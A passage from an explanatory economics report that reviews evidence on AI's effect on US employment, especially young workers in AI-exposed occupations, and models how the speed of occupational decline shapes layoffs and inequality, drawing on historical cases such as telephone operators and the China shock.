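They acknowledge that their method might overlook a small fire on the stove, but write that it "would clearly detect if the house was burning down." They give writers, translators and workers early in their careers as examples of groups that AI could already be affecting.

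Updates in 2026 gave similar results. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that early in the year the Budget Lab still found no unusual acceleration, and that people from highly exposed jobs were not staying unemployed longer than before. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that in its October 14 update, the lab found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment.

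Gimbel told Rogelberg that a recession would be the next big test, because it would give companies a stronger reason to adopt AI. She also distrusts companies that blame AI for layoffs, since that explanation sounds better to investors than admitting mismanagement. Even if employers' explanations are accurate, AI accounted for only 55,000 of the job cuts announced in the first 11 months of 2025, or 4.5 percent.

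### Workers aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment in one part of the workforce comes from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and followed employment in each through September 2025. They compared workers within the same firms so that a company's general cutbacks would not be mistaken for an effect of AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to the least exposed.

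The August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), extends the data to June 2026 and uses a simpler measure. The sample contains 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that used ADP throughout the period. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three groups.

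The 16 and 19 percent figures use different measures, so they can't be compared directly. By the newer measure, the shortfall grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent eleven months later. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Employers produced the gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Employment losses were greatest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mainly use it to assist their own work.

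Stanford's August indicators, which draw on 25,000 firms, show the same pattern in annual growth rates since ChatGPT's release. Employment of young workers shrank by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grew by 2 percent a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, employment grew by 1.1 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and 2 percent in the least exposed.

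The evidence is weaker in national survey data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with the American Community Survey for 2022 to 2024. The gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed young workers was 2.2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. Results from the two sources were close in professional, information and financial services, where both showed a gap of more than 20 points. They differed most in education, health and public administration, where the survey showed young people's employment growing faster in exposed occupations. Part of the difference may come from recent changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey.

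Adjusting for education also halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed groups, from 18 to 9 percent. That could mean that something other than AI is hurting young graduates. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. The original 16 percent figure also deserves less confidence now, because when the researchers improved their data processing, the within-firm estimates proved more sensitive to data-processing choices than the simple comparison did.

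The evidence for a large gap is therefore strong for business offices, where two independent sources agree, but weak for the economy as a whole.

Men and women may be faring differently. The payroll data show steeper average declines for young women than for young men, partly because more women work in exposed occupations. *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith, 2026) finds that men's employment has also grown faster than women's in the most exposed occupations, mainly because of workers without a bachelor's degree.

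### Graduates, layoffs and office jobs

The size of the change for new graduates depends on which outcome researchers measure. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among new graduates from the college majors most exposed to AI. Earnings fell partly because more of these graduates went into lower-paying sectors.

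Fairlie and Wu looked instead at unemployment among all recent graduates, using the Current Population Survey for June to August 2026. They found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who want a job but have stopped looking added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly either.

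These results are compatible. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the loss appears in earnings but not in unemployment. A fall confined to a few majors would also be hard to detect in a small survey of all graduates.

*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) groups the state's new unemployment insurance claims, a measure of layoffs, by the AI exposure of the worker's occupation. It found no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations through May 2026. Claims did rise among college-educated workers in those occupations, in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology sectors.

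In the September 2026 reading, claims from highly exposed occupations rose modestly from the month before but stayed within their usual range. The three-month average fell by 4.4 percent, to about 49,900, when the researchers classified occupations by what AI could do, and by 9.1 percent, to about 65,300, when they used data on actual AI use. The tracker would miss most of the hiring slowdown in the ADP data, however, because people who never get a first job generally can't claim unemployment insurance.

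A November report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US covers a larger group. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is now 1.5 million below its 2005–2019 trend. Measuring from April 2023, soon after a boom in pandemic hiring, probably makes the decline look larger. The report's researchers name the end of that boom and higher interest rates as possible causes besides AI.

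### Explanations other than AI

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that the decline among young workers came too soon for AI to be the main cause. They place the turning point months before ChatGPT's release, and almost half of the decline had happened by June 2023, seven months after the release. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that they attribute the decline mainly to the Federal Reserve raising interest rates by more than 5 percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023.

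Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect total employment but do not explain well why entry-level hiring fell so much more. In their August revision, they adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The estimated decline changed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percent, because the most sensitive occupations, such as construction work, tend to have low AI exposure. This test is weaker than it looks because they measured sensitivity from events before 2020 that mostly affected goods industries, and office work may have reacted differently in 2022.

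Their stronger argument is that the gap kept growing after interest rates had stabilized and begun to fall.

The decline in young people's employment in the most exposed occupations began before ChatGPT, but it has gone further than a return to pre-pandemic levels would explain. During the pandemic, their employment in these occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020 before it began to fall. By November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, it was back to roughly its relative level of 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen about 17 points below that level.

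A general shortage of openings is another possible explanation. Rodgers and Kassens, in the St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026), describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labor market in which companies fire few people and hire few. This hurts young people most, because they depend on new openings. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* reports that employment rates have grown more slowly for young adults than for other workers at every level of education. AI alone would not easily explain that, since its effects should fall mainly on people headed for office work.

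A slump shared by all young workers cannot by itself explain why those in exposed occupations did worse than the rest. It might help explain the gap if exposed occupations relied more on new hires, as occupations that people enter only after college do. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree.

Remote work is harder to rule out. Managers may struggle to train beginners they rarely see, and the occupations people can do from home are often ones AI can help with. Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a study by Lambert and Schindler in which remote work accounts for the decline in junior hiring. In the payroll data, most of the decline remains after adjusting for remote work. Fairlie and Wu find some sign that graduates' unemployment in summer 2026 was related to how easily people can do an occupation remotely.

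The most direct test compares employers that use AI with employers that don't, and the results conflict. The Stanford lab describes one American study in which junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers but no connection with whether their employer encouraged AI use. The Danish result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that AI caused the decline. However, companies that adopt AI also differ from others in ways that affect hiring, which makes these comparisons harder to interpret.

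Every study that ranks occupations by AI exposure has to separate the effect of AI from other factors that may vary with exposure. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists pandemic over-hiring, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers among these factors. AI has plausibly contributed to the decline in entry-level hiring, but nobody has yet established how much.

### How a large fall disappears in the total

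The payroll figures make it possible to calculate how much the decline among young workers could add to churn. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of the Stanford sample in November 2022, and about 57 percent of them worked in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Together that is 4.2 percent of all workers. Their number fell by 11 percent while total employment in the payroll data grew by about 6 percent, so their share of employment became

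4.2 × 0.89 ÷ 1.06 = 3.5 percent

They lost 0.7 points of share and other workers gained as much, so churn is at most 1.4 points in 43 months, or about 4 points per decade. The true figure is probably lower, because churn measures changes in occupations' shares regardless of workers' ages. If a company hires fewer junior programmers and more senior ones, the share of programmers may not change.

By comparison, sampling noise alone would add about 2 points of measured churn between two samples of 60,000 workers sorted into 20 broad groups. A 19 percent shortfall among exposed young workers could therefore be real and still not show up in the monthly survey. Even if all their jobs had disappeared, the resulting churn would be at most 8.4 points, or two-thirds of the total for the 2000s.

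The white-collar decline that Irwin and Brown report is also small on this scale. The group lost 700,000 jobs while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million. Since total employment is about 170 million, this lowers the group's share by a little under 1 percentage point, which adds less than 2 points of churn in three and a half years.

Churn would be much higher if the decline spread to older workers. The two most exposed groups employ 66 percent of all workers in the Stanford sample. If employment at every age had changed as it did among the young, falling by 11 percent in those groups and growing by 10 percent in the other three, the exposed groups' share would have shrunk to 61 percent. Churn would have been at least 9.8 points in 43 months, or 27 points per decade, about the same as in the 1940s. The national figure would be somewhat different, because ADP's clients employ a larger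 share of their workers in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. Still, a gap that reached workers in their thirties and forties would be a better early warning than a wider gap among the young. So far, the Stanford lab sees only muted signs of such a spread, up to age 34.

### What would count as leaving the range

A five-year window is a reasonable compromise between speed and reliability. The table converts three decades from the Economic Policy Institute's series into five-year equivalents, under the earlier assumptions of steady change and random drift.

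| Decade | Churn in ten years (points) | Five-year equivalent, steady change (points) | Five-year equivalent, random drift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 12.6 | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 1990s | 18.6 | 9.3 | 13.2 |
| 1940s | 26.8 | 13.4 | 19.0 |

The best data for this test come from the American Community Survey, whose large sample would reduce noise to about 1.4 points among 400 equal-sized occupations. Researchers could compare 2022 with 2027, using the same list of occupations for both years and making it about as detailed as the list used for the table.

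Churn above 13 points would mean that the job mix was changing faster than in any decade since 1980. Churn above 19 points would be outside the historical range since 1940 under either assumption. Churn between 13 and 19 points could match the record pace only if occupations kept moving in the same direction for the following five years.

A single measurement starting in 2022 would not be enough, because the pandemic was still affecting employment that year and jobs returning to normal would count as churn. Repeating the test for 2023 to 2028 would help, as would a second comparison that starts in 2019. To connect the change with AI, researchers would also need to find that the pace rose after 2022 and that occupations exposed to AI accounted for most of the losses.

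Outright job losses need a separate threshold. In ITIF's figures, they peaked in the 1940s at almost 9 percent of all jobs over the decade. Losing more than 4.5 percent in five years, or about 7.7 million jobs at today's level of employment, would exceed that pace. The fall in white-collar employment since April 2023 equals about 0.4 percent of all jobs, although losses in individual white-collar occupations could add up to more.

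No such threshold exists yet for young workers. The payroll series goes back only to 2018, and the pandemic covers much of the period before ChatGPT's release. A gap of 19 percent may be unprecedented, or it may be typical for beginners when a technology reaches their occupation. Economists could find out by using old census samples to measure how 22- to 25-year-olds fared in typing and clerical work as computers spread.

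## Working out what speed does to displaced workers and to inequality

When an occupation shrinks by half, it adds about the same amount to churn whether the decline takes five years or twenty, and whether employers lay workers off or stop replacing those who leave. But the number of people forced out can differ greatly. Workers leave every occupation all the time, so a slower decline gives employers more years to cut jobs by not replacing them.

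### How many layoffs natural exit can prevent

Natural exit means workers leaving an occupation voluntarily, for example to retire, return to school or take other work. If workers leave faster than the occupation shrinks, employers don't need to lay anyone off.

The closest official measure is the occupational separation rate, which Wolf and Lockard (2018) explain in *Occupational separations*. BLS projected that 11.0 percent of workers would leave their occupation each year from 2016 to 2026, with about 4.7 percent leaving the labor force and 6.4 percent moving to a different kind of work. BLS counts people as leaving the labor force only if they were in it for four consecutive months and out of it for the same four months a year later. It counts a change of occupation only if the worker moves between two of 22 major occupational groups, so it counts a parts salesperson who takes a healthcare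 job but not one who moves to general retail.

Halving an occupation over 20 years takes a fall of 3.4 percent a year. Halving it over five years takes 12.9 percent a year. Let d be the annual rate of decline, e the annual rate of exit and f the fraction of jobs lost by the end. Each year a fraction d of the current jobs disappears and a fraction e of the current workers leaves, and employers lay off the difference. If d is greater than e, the number displaced, as a fraction of the original workforce, is

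D = f × (1 − e ÷ d)

If d is smaller than e, nobody loses a job involuntarily. The table uses the 11 percent rate and assumes that employment stays level once it has halved.

| Per 100 original jobs | No decline | Halved over 20 years | Halved over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual fall (%) | 0 | 3.4 | 12.9 |
| Workers laid off | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Openings for newcomers, first 5 years | 55 | 35 | 0 |
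| Openings for newcomers, 20 years | 220 | 111 | 83 |

At this rate, an occupation needs at least about six years to halve without layoffs. If it halves faster than that, displacement rises steeply, to 31 workers per 100 if the decline takes two years and 39 if it takes one. But newcomers who would otherwise have found work in the occupation are the first to lose from a faster decline, and layoff counts don't include them.

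Exit rates also vary a lot. BLS expected 16.3 percent of bartenders to leave each year but only 2.6 percent of surgeons, whose training is long and of little use in other occupations. The next table applies the formula to some of the major groups.

| Occupational group | Annual exit rate (%) | Fastest halving without layoffs (years) | Laid off per 100 if halved in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and serving | 17.0 | 3.7 | 0 |
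| Sales | 13.6 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Office and administrative support | 11.2 | 5.8 | 7 |
| Business and financial | 8.9 | 7.4 | 16 |
| Management | 7.9 | 8.4 | 19 |
| Computer and mathematical | 6.5 | 10.3 | 25 |
| Legal | 6.0 | 11.2 | 27 |

A rapid decline would therefore cause more layoffs among programmers and lawyers than among shop or restaurant staff. AI is already good at much of what programmers and lawyers do.

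No official projection comes near these speeds. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects that employment in office and administrative support will fall 4 percent by 2035, or about 75,000 jobs a year, while about 2.1 million people leave the group each year at its exit rate. BLS's *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions* notes that in most declining occupations, more workers leave than jobs are lost. In the 2016 to 2026 projections, the only exceptions were locomotive firers and respiratory therapy technicians.

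### Why the official exit rate may be too generous

The 11 percent rate includes some layoffs. BLS does not ask why people left their occupations, so a clerk who is laid off and then takes a warehouse job counts as having changed occupation. Using the rate to measure natural exit therefore understates displacement.

Voluntary moves also depend on vacancies elsewhere. A bookkeeper can leave for a sales job if only bookkeeping is shrinking, but if AI reduced employment in offices, sales and legal services together, fewer workers could move. The cautious assumption is that only departures from the labor force continue, at 4.7 percent a year. Halving an occupation without layoffs would then take at least 14 years, and halving it in five would displace 32 of every 100 workers. In office and administrative support, which has about 19 million jobs, halving employment in five years would mean roughly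 6 million layoffs under this assumption, compared with 1.3 million if voluntary moves to other occupations also continued.

The exit rate would probably also fall during a long hiring freeze. Age and education strongly affect who leaves. BLS's *Occupational separations*, a companion article, gives the example of a worker who has only a 2.1 percent chance of leaving the labor force in a year and a 1.4 percent chance of changing occupation. If young, mobile workers leave and nobody replaces them, workers like this one will make up a larger share of the occupation until they reach retirement age.

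Departures also don't happen where employers want to make cuts. An insurance company that closes one claims office can't rely on resignations at its competitors to reduce its own staff.

There are errors in the other direction too. The official rate leaves out short absences and moves within a major group, and an employer can train its own staff for other work. Even so, the result depends heavily on how BLS estimates exits. Until 2016, it inferred them from changes in the size of each age group over five years, which gave a rate of only 2.4 percent. Wolf and Lockard point out that this implied an average of 42 years in one occupation. If that rate were right, even an occupation that took 20 years to shrink by half would displace 15 of every 100 workers.

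If Amodei's warning came true over five years and half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappeared, the number of those jobs would also fall by 12.9 percent a year. People leave entry-level positions through promotion as well as by changing occupation, so employers could cut those positions quickly with few layoffs. The cuts would mainly hurt people who never got a first job. The gap among young workers in the ADP payroll data also arose because fewer of them were hired.

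### Why some transitions take generations

The exit calculation covers only shrinking occupations. Displaced workers and newcomers also need jobs to move into, and *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) models how quickly they do so.

In their model, firms can use two technologies, and an innovation makes one of them more productive. Workers differ in their skills. Skills are "specific" if people who are productive with one technology are much less productive with the other. Current workers switch technologies if the pay gap makes up for what they lose by leaving work they are good at. People entering the labor market choose which skills to acquire based on the pay they expect over their whole career.

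When skills transfer easily, older workers move soon after the innovation arrives, so employment shifts quickly and the pay gap stays small. When skills are too specific to transfer easily, few current workers can move. Pay then jumps for people already in the occupations that benefit, which gives young people a strong reason to train for them. The job mix changes only as new workers replace retiring ones, which takes decades.

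Adão and colleagues compared two periods in census data on men aged 16 to 64. For 1900 to 1940, they measured how heavily each occupation depended on manufacturing, where electricity and assembly lines were raising productivity. For 1980 to 2019, they measured how much the industries employing each occupation spent on information and communications technology.

| | Manufacturing innovations, from 1900 | Information technology, from 1980 |
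|---|---|---|
| Employment in exposed occupations | Rose by 1920 | Rose only after 2000 |
| Pay in exposed occupations | Little change in manufacturing's pay advantage | Rose by 1990, then the advantage faded |
| Extra response of workers under 30, compared with those 30 and over | 21% larger | 124% larger |

Over 40 years, the shift toward exposed occupations was about half as large in the computer era. Pay rose long before employment did, which is hard to explain if employers were just slow to want these workers. To see whether skills explain it, the researchers compared the mix of manual, routine and cognitive tasks across occupations. They found that computer-intensive occupations differed more from the rest of the economy than factory work had in 1900.

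The early evidence is more limited. No census collected income data before 1940, so the pay comparison relies on other records, and the researchers had to apply modern task descriptions to the occupations of 1900. They also can't fully separate the effects of electrification from those of the First World War and the Depression, though they got similar results when they based the analysis on industries' electricity use instead of on all manufacturing.

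An earlier version of the study, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations* (2020), concludes that transitions driven by innovations in cognitive work are especially slow and unequal. This is compatible with the exit calculation, in which slowness protects workers, because the two concern different speeds. The exit calculation concerns how slowly the old occupation shrinks, while the model concerns how slowly people reach the growing occupations, which is a result of their skills rather than a cause of harm. The worst case is an old occupation that shrinks quickly while people are slow to move into the growing ones.

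AI could produce that combination if the growing occupations needed skills that few office workers have. But it could also make skills less specific to one occupation. If AI lets people with little training do a specialist's work, they have more occupations to move into.

### A model that changes only the speed

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, fixes the total number of jobs that automation eliminates and varies only how quickly it happens. Adoption follows an S-shaped curve. If automation eventually eliminates a fraction i of jobs and κ measures the speed of adoption, the yearly flow of displaced workers peaks at

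i × κ ÷ 4

For example, let i be 10 percent. With κ at 0.2, adoption takes about 22 years to go from 10 to 90 percent complete, and displacement peaks at 0.5 percent of workers a year. With κ at 0.8, it takes five and a half years and displacement peaks at 2 percent.

Displaced workers wait for retraining. Each year some find new work and others leave the labor force for good, and more of them leave when many people are waiting or the remaining occupations pay poorly. Faster adoption therefore raises peak unemployment and leaves more people permanently out of the labor force. Wages in the remaining occupations first fall, because many retrained workers arrive at once, and later end up higher than under slow adoption, because fewer people compete for the jobs. Average wages could then be misleading, since they exclude everyone who left.

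Levy Yeyati concludes that companies will adopt automation faster than is best for society, because no company is harmed when it makes other people wait longer for retraining. In the model, the best speed of adoption rises with retraining capacity, which supports investing in retraining first and then letting adoption accelerate.

The model shows how speed could do harm, but much of the result comes from its assumptions. In the simple version, a constant fraction of the people in the queue retrains each year, so doubling the queue doubles the number who retrain. Speed raises permanent exit because the model assumes that crowding and low pay discourage people, and that those who give up never return. The model also places everyone who loses a job in the queue. In reality, natural exit would absorb many of the losses in a slow transition and fewer in a fast one, so in this respect the model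 understates the advantage of going slowly.

### Workers in gradually shrinking occupations

The best evidence on what gradual decline does to individual careers comes from Sweden. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) followed workers from 1986 to 2013, using administrative records that include measures of cognitive and other skills. They compared people whose occupations later declined with similar people whose occupations did not. According to the summary of a 2019 version with the same title, they used old forecasts of occupational employment to avoid counting declines that workers had seen coming.

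Over 28 years, workers in declining occupations lost 2 to 5 percent of their average cumulative earnings, or about 7 to 17 months of pay. The loss came from lower pay while employed, fewer years in work, and more time in unemployment and retraining. Workers who started near the bottom of their occupation's pay range lost considerably more than average.

These losses are modest for people whose line of work was disappearing. Swedish retraining and unemployment benefits may have helped keep them small, as may the pace of change. The comparison is between workers whose occupations declined and workers whose occupations didn't, so it can't show what would have happened to the same people if the decline had taken five years.

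In *This Job Is "Getting Old"*, Autor and Dorn (2009) reasoned that occupations grow by hiring young people and shrink by hiring fewer of them. They found that shrinking occupations in the United States did grow older on average. An aging workforce is therefore a sign that an occupation is shrinking mainly through reduced hiring, and if the decline later speeds up, older workers hold most of the remaining jobs. Between 1980 and 2005, local areas that had specialized in middle-skill work lost much of it. Growth in low-skill occupations made up for nearly all the losses among workers without a college education, while college-educated workers moved into both higher-skill and lower-skill occupations.

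### Telephone operators and the China shock

A decline that looks gradual nationally can be sudden in one city. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switching in more than half of the American telephone network, one city at a time. When a city's exchange switched to dial service, it eliminated most of its operators' jobs.

*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used the different dates of these switches to measure the effects. Operating a switchboard had been among the most common jobs for young American women. Those who came of age after the switch in their city were no less likely to have a job than similar women elsewhere, because clerical and service work grew enough to replace the lost positions. But when Feigenbaum and Gross linked individual census records across a decade, they found that women who were operators at the time of the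 switch were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or out of work.

The city recovered, but the operators did not fully share in its recovery. The study gives strong evidence about what abrupt automation does to current workers. But it compares cities that had switched with cities that had not yet switched, and no city automated slowly enough to allow a comparison between abrupt and gradual automation. The economy was also creating other office jobs when the operators were displaced, whereas a broad AI system might reduce such jobs at the same time as it displaces workers.

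Job losses concentrated in a few places can do lasting damage even when the national total is small. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson studied 722 local labor markets from 1990 to 2007, when American imports from China rose rapidly. They used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries to separate the effect of Chinese supply from that of American demand. For every additional $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade, the share of working-age people with manufacturing jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Unemployment and disability payments also rose.

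Acemoglu and colleagues later estimated that Chinese competition reduced US employment by 2 to 2.4 million jobs between 1999 and 2011. That is less than 2 percent of employment and would add at most 3 or 4 points to churn over 12 years. Yet *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), by Autor, Dorn and Hanson, found that employment rates and incomes in the hardest-hit places were still depressed in 2019, about a decade after import growth had leveled off.

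Those places did eventually add jobs, but *Places versus People* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) finds that the new jobs were often in low-paid services and went largely to people who had been too young to work when the shock arrived. This resembles the transition through new generations that Adão and colleagues describe. The China shock is weaker evidence about speed, because the places that lost jobs fastest generally also lost the most jobs, and the studies measure the combined effect of size, speed and geographic concentration.

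### Losing a job at a bad time

A burst of layoffs can also make each layoff more costly to the worker, since more people are looking for work at once. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) used Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to follow men who had worked for at least three years at a company with 50 or more employees and then lost their jobs in a mass layoff. They added up the men's lost earnings over the next 20 years, giving less weight to later losses. The total equaled 1.4 years of previous pay for men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6 percent, and 2.8 years for those who lost them when it was above 8 percent.

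The two effects multiply. The table combines these figures with the exit calculation to give the total loss among laid-off workers when an occupation of 100 people halves in five years.

| Annual exit rate | Workers laid off | Loss if unemployment is below 6% (years of pay) | Loss if unemployment is above 8% (years of pay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.0% | 7.5 | 11 | 21 |
| 4.7% | 32 | 45 | 89 |

The totals are rough because Davis and von Wachter studied established male employees, who usually have more to lose than young or recently hired workers. Still, the loss is about eight times as large when unemployment is high and other employers have few vacancies. A fast decline across many occupations could cause both. The top of Amodei's range, 20 percent unemployment, would be far above any rate in the period Davis and von Wachter studied.

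Occupations have declined less steadily than averages per decade suggest. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Jaimovich and Siu found that about nine-tenths of the fall in routine employment since the mid-1980s happened within about a year of a recession. If an occupation halved over 20 years, with all the losses in four recession years and level employment in between, it would shrink by 15.9 percent in each of those four years. At an 11 percent annual exit rate, employers would lay off 15 of every 100 original workers in total, twice as many as if the occupation had halved steadily over five years.

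Exit rates seem to change little in recessions. Wolf and Lockard report that transfers between occupations averaged 4.2 percent from 2008 to 2010 and 4.4 percent in other years, with no change in departures from the labor force. But the figures combine voluntary and forced moves. People usually quit less when jobs are scarce, so layoffs may have partly offset a drop in resignations.

Graetz and Michaels (2017) examined 71 recessions in 17 countries and found no sign that technology was slowing the recovery of employment outside the United States. Recessions may give companies a reason to automate, as Gimbel expects will happen with AI, but national policies and institutions seem to affect how employment recovers.

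The comparison between good and bad labor markets comes closest to isolating what makes a burst harmful, because it follows people who suffered the same kind of loss under different conditions. But it doesn't compare faster and slower declines in an occupation. A direct test would compare places where the same occupation lost the same share of its jobs over different lengths of time, and follow the original workers for at least a decade. Researchers could use old census records to do this for occupations such as typists, if those jobs disappeared much faster in some cities than in others.

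### Wages during Britain's industrialization

Britain's early industrial period shows that change spread over generations can also leave most workers with little of the gain. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for prices rose by only 12 percent. Profits took a growing share of national income. Over the rest of the century, wages grew faster than output per worker.

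Historians disagree about the size of the gap because few records of prices and wages survive. Charles Feinstein estimated that real wages rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s, which is close to Allen's estimate. Gregory Clark used different prices and found considerably faster growth. Allen rejected parts of Clark's price index and again estimated wages close to Feinstein's.

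Even if Allen is right, machines were not the only reason wages lagged. Britain's population was growing rapidly, and the country fought a long war with France. In Allen's account, wages lagged because industry needed more capital than the country was saving, so a larger share of income went to the owners of capital, who saved and invested more of it. This history counts against the idea that workers share in the gains whenever change is slow, but it gives no estimate of the effect of speed.

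### Who would bear a burst of AI job losses

The faster employers cut an occupation, the more the burden shifts from young people to established workers. Employers can shrink an occupation slowly by not hiring, which harms people at the start of their careers. Once the decline outpaces the rate at which workers retire or quit, employers have to dismiss established workers. Older workers have fewer years in which to recover the cost of retraining, and the evidence on computers suggests that they seldom move into growing occupations.

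Missing a first job can harm a worker for longer than a single year's figures show, because people learn much of their work by doing it. If companies stop hiring junior accountants, they will have fewer people ready to become senior accountants a decade later. Accountants hired before the freeze might then earn more because they are scarce, while people a few years younger never acquire the same skills.

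Moving up by changing employers had become harder for American workers before employers adopted generative AI. *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder* (Baksy, Caratelli and Engbom, 2026) estimates from survey data for 1982 to 2023 that employed Americans are now about half as likely to receive a better-paying offer from another employer as they were in the 1980s. Displaced workers often restart in a worse job and then move up through such offers. A burst of layoffs today might therefore do more lasting damage than one of the same size forty years ago.

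Fewer chances of promotion can also cancel out much of a rise in pay. Knowledge at Wharton's *Automation doesn't just cut jobs it slows career progression* describes research which found that, from 2000 to 2016, rising wages added about $16,100 to workers' expected lifetime earnings, but weaker career progression took away almost $12,500 of that. Pinar Yildirim, one of the researchers, attributes the problem to a "missing middle rung of the career ladder." Where chances of moving up were better, college education was 1.1 percentage points higher and homebuilding about 23 percent higher, which suggests that people invest more when they expect to advance.

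These effects can pass to the next generation. Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* cites nineteenth-century shoemakers who lost their trade to mechanization and could not find comparable careers. Their children also had worse prospects because they could no longer follow their fathers into the trade. A parent who loses a profession today also loses contacts and practical knowledge that might have helped a child enter it.

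Low earners are likely to lose the most relative to their income, as they did within occupations in Sweden. *Trade Adjustment* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Song, 2014) found that among American workers exposed to Chinese competition, high earners tended to leave manufacturing with little loss, while low earners moved between exposed employers and kept losing income. A burst of AI layoffs could hit better-paid people first, since it would start in offices. They would lose more dollars each, but they usually have more savings and better contacts. If they took jobs that would otherwise have gone to people with less education, some of the losses would fall on workers whose own tasks AI can't do.

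People in the same occupation could also fare very differently. Freund and Mann (2025), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, model workers in an occupation as differing in their skill at each of its tasks. When AI takes over some tasks, the others take up more of the job. An accountant who was quick with figures but poor with clients would lose, while a colleague with the opposite strengths would gain, even if neither changed occupation. Such effects would increase inequality without adding to churn or layoffs. Speed matters here too, because a worker with several years' warning has time to learn the remaining tasks or look for a more suitable occupation.

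Education no longer offers clear protection. Graduates work in many of the occupations where AI can do the most, and the earlier table shows that people leave legal and computer occupations slowly. But graduates have often recovered from past changes better than other workers. Which matters more will depend on whether graduates' knowledge is still valuable in the work AI leaves for people.

Job losses from AI would probably be spread more widely across the country than those from the China shock. Factories making furniture or clothing clustered in particular towns, but nearly every town has clerks, bookkeepers and customer service staff. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.8 million customer service representatives in 2024. Losses spread this widely would be less likely to ruin a whole local economy, though a town that depends on one large call center could still suffer as factory towns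 did. But moving would not help a laid-off clerk, who would find the same shortage of openings in the next city. The largest losses in dollars would fall on areas with many well-paid office workers, such as the San Francisco Bay Area, where unemployment claims from exposed occupations have already risen.

### The case for a quick transition

Slow change does harm too, much of it to people who are not yet working. In the 20-year decline above, 111 newcomers enter the occupation for every 100 original jobs. Some of them will spend years learning skills that are losing their value. A quick decline is easier to notice, so young people can train for something else before they commit to the occupation.

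Faster adoption also brings the benefits sooner. Over 20 years, an occupation that starts with 100 jobs uses about 1,470 years of work if it halves slowly, and about 1,140 if it halves in five years and then stays level. If output is the same in both cases, the faster path frees about 330 years of work for other uses. Laid-off workers lost between 11 and 89 years of pay in total. If the freed labor is worth what it was paid before, 3 to 27 percent of the gain would fully compensate those workers.

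This calculation leaves out the cost of the AI, and it depends on people soon finding work about as valuable as their old jobs. If they don't, much of the gain disappears. Displaced workers are also rarely compensated automatically. The savings go first to companies and their customers, and a displaced 55-year-old receives little of them unless a government or employer arranges it.

The model by Adão and colleagues is a more careful version of the same argument. In it, when workers can't move easily, consumption takes longer to rise, and the gains go mostly to future generations. The researchers measure how easily workers move by how strongly relative labor supply responds to relative pay in the short run. Raising that response from zero to 3 percent for each 1 percent rise in relative pay reduces the welfare lost to slow adjustment by a third. Because the gain in the model comes from making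 workers more mobile, it supports helping people reach new work sooner, but not eliminating their old jobs sooner.

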